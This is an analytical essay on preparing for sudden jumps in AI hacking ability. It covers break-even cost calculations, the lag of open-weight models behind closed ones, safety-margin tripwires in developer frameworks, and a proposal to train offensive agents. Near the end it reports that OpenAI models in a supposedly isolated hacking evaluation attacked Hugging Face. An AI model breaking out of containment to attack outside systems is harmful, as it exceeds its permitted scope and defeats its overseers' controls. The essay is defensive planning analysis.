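Suppose replacing the hospital group's servers a year early costs an extra $600,000, and an attack through the old ones would cost $12 million. The group should act early if the chance of that attack is above 5%.

Now suppose AI progress has stalled. The group puts the chance of an attack over the next year at 2% if the stall lasts and 25% if it ends in a jump. If q is the chance of a jump that year, the overall chance of an attack is 2% + 23% × q, which exceeds 5% when q is above about 13%. The group should therefore act early if it thinks the chance of a jump is higher than that.

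Ott and colleagues' clustering of benchmark histories suggests that perhaps two in five long flat stretches ended in a burst. If such stretches usually last three years, the chance of a burst is about 15% a year, just above the group's break-even point. But nobody has measured how long they last, and a burst on a benchmark may not lead to an attack on a hospital.

The example also shows that the dispute about how often stalls end in jumps matters only for measures that are neither very cheap nor very expensive to take early. If being early cost only $200,000, the break-even chance of an attack would be 1.7%, and the group should act even if it were certain that the stall would last. If being early cost $3.6 million, the break-even chance would be 30%, and even a certain jump would not justify acting.

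### Which measures need warning?

| Measure | Does it need warning? | What a sudden jump does |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security and fast repairs | No | Makes them more valuable |
| Early access for defenders and staged release | Only the developer needs it, before release | Leaves defenders with the head start and nothing more |
| Regular evaluations with a safety margin | Yes, unless the margin is bigger than the jump | Can carry a model past the danger point between two tests |
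| Plans triggered by an indicator | Yes | Can set off the trigger when it is already too late |

Basic security is the best preparation because it is useful at any level of AI capability. After AISI's December test, Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, know what is connected and who owns it, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and practise their response to an attack. He acknowledged that none of this was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Most serious incidents at large organisations still begin in familiar ways, and a tested backup limits the damage from a break-in whether a person or an AI agent was responsible.

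Organisations can also follow some of this advice very quickly. Haigh told them to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them. The hospital group may need eighteen months to replace its servers, but it could cut some of them off from the internet this week. That would give the group more time to replace them, but they would still need replacing because an intruder who is already inside the network could attack them.

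Using AI for defence takes more preparation. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC describe using it to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. They advise organisations to prepare now so that defenders can keep an advantage as AI improves. This makes sense even if nobody knows when better models will arrive. For example, an organisation can list its servers now, which will help because an agent can't protect a server that its owner has forgotten about.

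### How long does a head start last?

If a developer gives defenders a powerful model first, they keep their advantage until attackers can get an equally good one. Attackers may steal a model or misuse a public one, but how long the advantage lasts is easiest to measure with open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers can't withdraw.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the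 true lag may be slightly shorter.

Attackers who wait also pay less. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI's costs were $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. An attacker who can tolerate many failures could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5.

AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would soon match the April jump. By July, open models had not matched it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, placed Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, well below the frontier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The leading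 American models gained full control on 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 gained it on none.

A month later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that attackers now have models similar to Mythos Preview. They are not neutral, because they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, but the numbers are specific. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance.

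Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag using Epoch AI's index, which combines many hacking benchmarks. On that index, GLM-5.3, released in August, matches the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both results can be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at writing exploits. A defender who worries mainly about exploits should assume a head start of about four months, and one who worries about whole operations can perhaps assume six or seven.

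At the rate Mosk estimated, four months would be enough for Project Glasswing's partners to disclose only about a fifth of the flaws they had found.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between warning of a dangerous ability and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should use it to make society more resilient instead of trying to keep the ability out of the wrong hands forever.

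Toner's argument rests on the falling cost of reaching any fixed level of performance. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford to train one. But hacking a power grid takes only a fixed level of ability, which soon becomes cheap to reach. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Permanent restrictions would therefore have to cover more and more people and would work less and less well.

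She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of dangerous models, and researchers can get better at forecasting what the next models will do. So the buffer has two parts:

buffer = time between the forecast and the first capable model + time until such models are widely available

With an open-weight lag of four to seven months, defenders who need 12 months to prepare need a forecast five to eight months before the first capable model appears. The hospital group needs 18 months to prepare, so it needs a forecast 11 to 14 months ahead. If forecasters don't foresee a jump, defenders have only the four to seven months of lag.

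Forecasts of AI progress have not been reliable enough for defenders to plan around. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing in September, solved it. A hospital should not base its timetable on a forecast when even the test's designers predicted wrongly.

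The buffer can also vanish. Toner worries about a new technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking. The worry is realistic because neither a better harness nor extra reinforcement learning requires a new base model. If someone published a method as cheap and effective for hacking as DeepSeek's was for mathematics, anyone with enough chips could immediately apply it to an open-weight model. Staged release would not protect against that, but basic security would.

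### When both sides have the same model

Once the head start ends, the balance depends on which side gets more out of the same technology. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect attackers to gain more in the short term. They divided cyberattacks into seven steps, from scouting a target to causing damage, and graded the evidence of AI's effect on each. The grades range from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use, with research papers and early real cases in between.

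Most of the AI-driven attacks on software that Wenbo Guo and colleagues found had happened only in research, but AI was already in large-scale use for phishing and fraud. AI was helping defenders detect threats but had done little to help them prioritise or repair flaws. The researchers think the balance could eventually favour defenders if they coordinate. Among other things, they recommend giving defenders early access to new models.

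Much of their 2025 evidence is out of date, but the problem with repairs remains. Suppose a software maker publishes a fix that takes 20 days to reach its users. If attackers need 30 days to work out the flaw from the fix, nearly everyone is protected in time. If AI cuts those 30 days to one, users are exposed for 19 days, and using AI to write the fix sooner doesn't shorten that period.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, using about $1,000 of computing power, produced working attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. Early access to a better model is therefore worth much more to a company that can deliver repairs quickly. For most organisations, installing updates automatically would probably help more than such access.

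### Safety margins and tripwires

Developers also plan for jumps. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes policies in which a company names a dangerous capability in advance and promises stronger security or safeguards if its models reach it. Painter is policy director at METR, which helped develop the idea. These policies are attractive because nobody has to agree on when the capability will arrive, or pay for the safeguards before then.

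Such a promise works only if the company tests often enough. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed to test models whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set the intervals at a fourfold increase and six months. The rule about time matters because gains like R1's come from further training an existing model. Three months is long enough for about ten training runs like R1-Zero's.

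The company also has to set the alarm below the danger point. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete eight-hour hacking tasks, the company tests every three months, and the safeguards take two months to install. In the worst case, a model crosses the alarm level just after a test, and five months pass before the safeguards are in place. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.1-fold in that time, so the company should set the alarm at 3.8-hour tasks.

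To allow for a jump of two doublings as well, the company has to set the alarm at 57 minutes. Testing every month instead of every three would raise this only to 77 minutes, because more frequent tests help catch steady growth but do little about a jump. If no jump comes, the wider margin sets off the alarm more than nine months earlier than necessary, and customers face restrictions during those months on a model that isn't dangerous yet. A company that assumes approximate continuity, as Google DeepMind does, can justify a much narrower margin because it expects no large jumps.

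Organisations outside the AI companies can set tripwires too, but some indicators can give little warning. A bank that had decided in July to act when an open-weight model first gained full control on ExploitBench would have seen a score of zero and then, in August, a model that could do it and that anyone could download. Closed models would have been a better indicator, because they had passed the same point months earlier. A measure that gives partial credit would also have been better. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and Kimi K3 32.2% on average progress through each exploit, so open models were improving while their count of complete successes was still zero.

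### Slow diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a new capability changes the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices. If AI spreads the same way, a jump on a benchmark is no reason to expect a jump in harm, and defenders have more time to prepare than the benchmarks suggest.

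The autumn of 2026 is an early test. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, revisits what he had written a few weeks earlier: that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month with little visible effect, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Then came what people called "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, along with more reported hacks. Lambert largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous. He expects an expensive period in which the software industry changes how it works, but not a collapse of public infrastructure. He also points out that an exploit is only one step, since an attacker with a browser exploit still has to get people to visit the website that carries it.

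The argument about slow adoption applies less well to attackers. A hospital must train its staff, satisfy regulators and keep its wards running while it changes its systems, whereas a criminal group can try a new tool the same afternoon and drop it if it fails. Zhuo and colleagues note that the first phishing kits were unreliable but still made money. A few quick adopters can cause serious harm, while a defence protects only those who have installed it. Slow adoption is therefore a reason for defenders to start sooner. In its forecast to 2027, the NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that become more vulnerable.

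Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case about what to build. They prefer resilience to restricting the technology, which leads to much the same basic measures as Haigh's.

False alarms are a better reason to hold back. If the hospital group spends $600,000 preparing for a jump that has a 13% chance of happening, then about seven times out of eight the jump won't come. Even if the spending is right on average, a false alarm can make the next request for money harder. Acting too quickly is also dangerous. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. Advice to fix flaws within hours therefore has to leave time for testing.

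For the risks of automating AI research, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, favours early policies that have benefits even if the risks prove unlikely, and that do little to slow the spread of existing AI. The same test is useful for defenders. Backups and automatic updates pass easily. A long ban on releasing models would fail, and so would an expensive product that is useful only against attackers who don't exist yet.

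### Should defenders train AI to attack?

Zhuo and colleagues' main proposal goes much further than backups. They want researchers to build better tests of every stage of an attack, then use reinforcement learning to train agents to hack in cyber ranges, which are replicas of real networks. In February 2026, they described most hacking agents as ordinary models following a fixed workflow written by experts, and considered trained agents underexplored.

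They propose three protections against misuse. Developers would test each version of an agent and assign it to a tier that determines who may use it and where. The strongest agents would operate only inside isolated ranges that record every action. The agents themselves would never reach the public, but developers would use the agents' findings to produce repairs, tests and separate agents that can only defend.

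The obvious risk is that someone steals the agent or copies the method. Zhuo and colleagues criticise other people's safeguards because models behind access controls can leak and others can rebuild them independently, but they don't explain why their own agents would be safer. Physical isolation would help, but it is hard to get right. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated the following month and found that the models had been taking part in a hacking evaluation and were supposed to be isolated.

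The events of April changed the choice Zhuo and colleagues described. If general-purpose models such as Mythos Preview learn to hack as a by-product, refusing to train specialised agents won't prevent the ability from existing, so there is less reason to refuse. But there is also less need for specialised agents, because defenders can already search their own software with a general model, as the Glasswing partners did. A specialised agent would have to find enough additional flaws to justify the risk of creating it, and Zhuo and colleagues don't estimate how many it would find.

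The plan to release only defensive results is sensible, but the Firefox experiment exposed a weakness in it. A skilled reader can work out what was wrong with the old version from a repair or from the test that checks it. If offensive agents produced thousands of repairs and their makers published them faster than users could install them, attackers would have thousands of hints about flaws that users had not yet fixed. Before building stronger agents to find flaws, defenders should make sure they can deliver the fixes.
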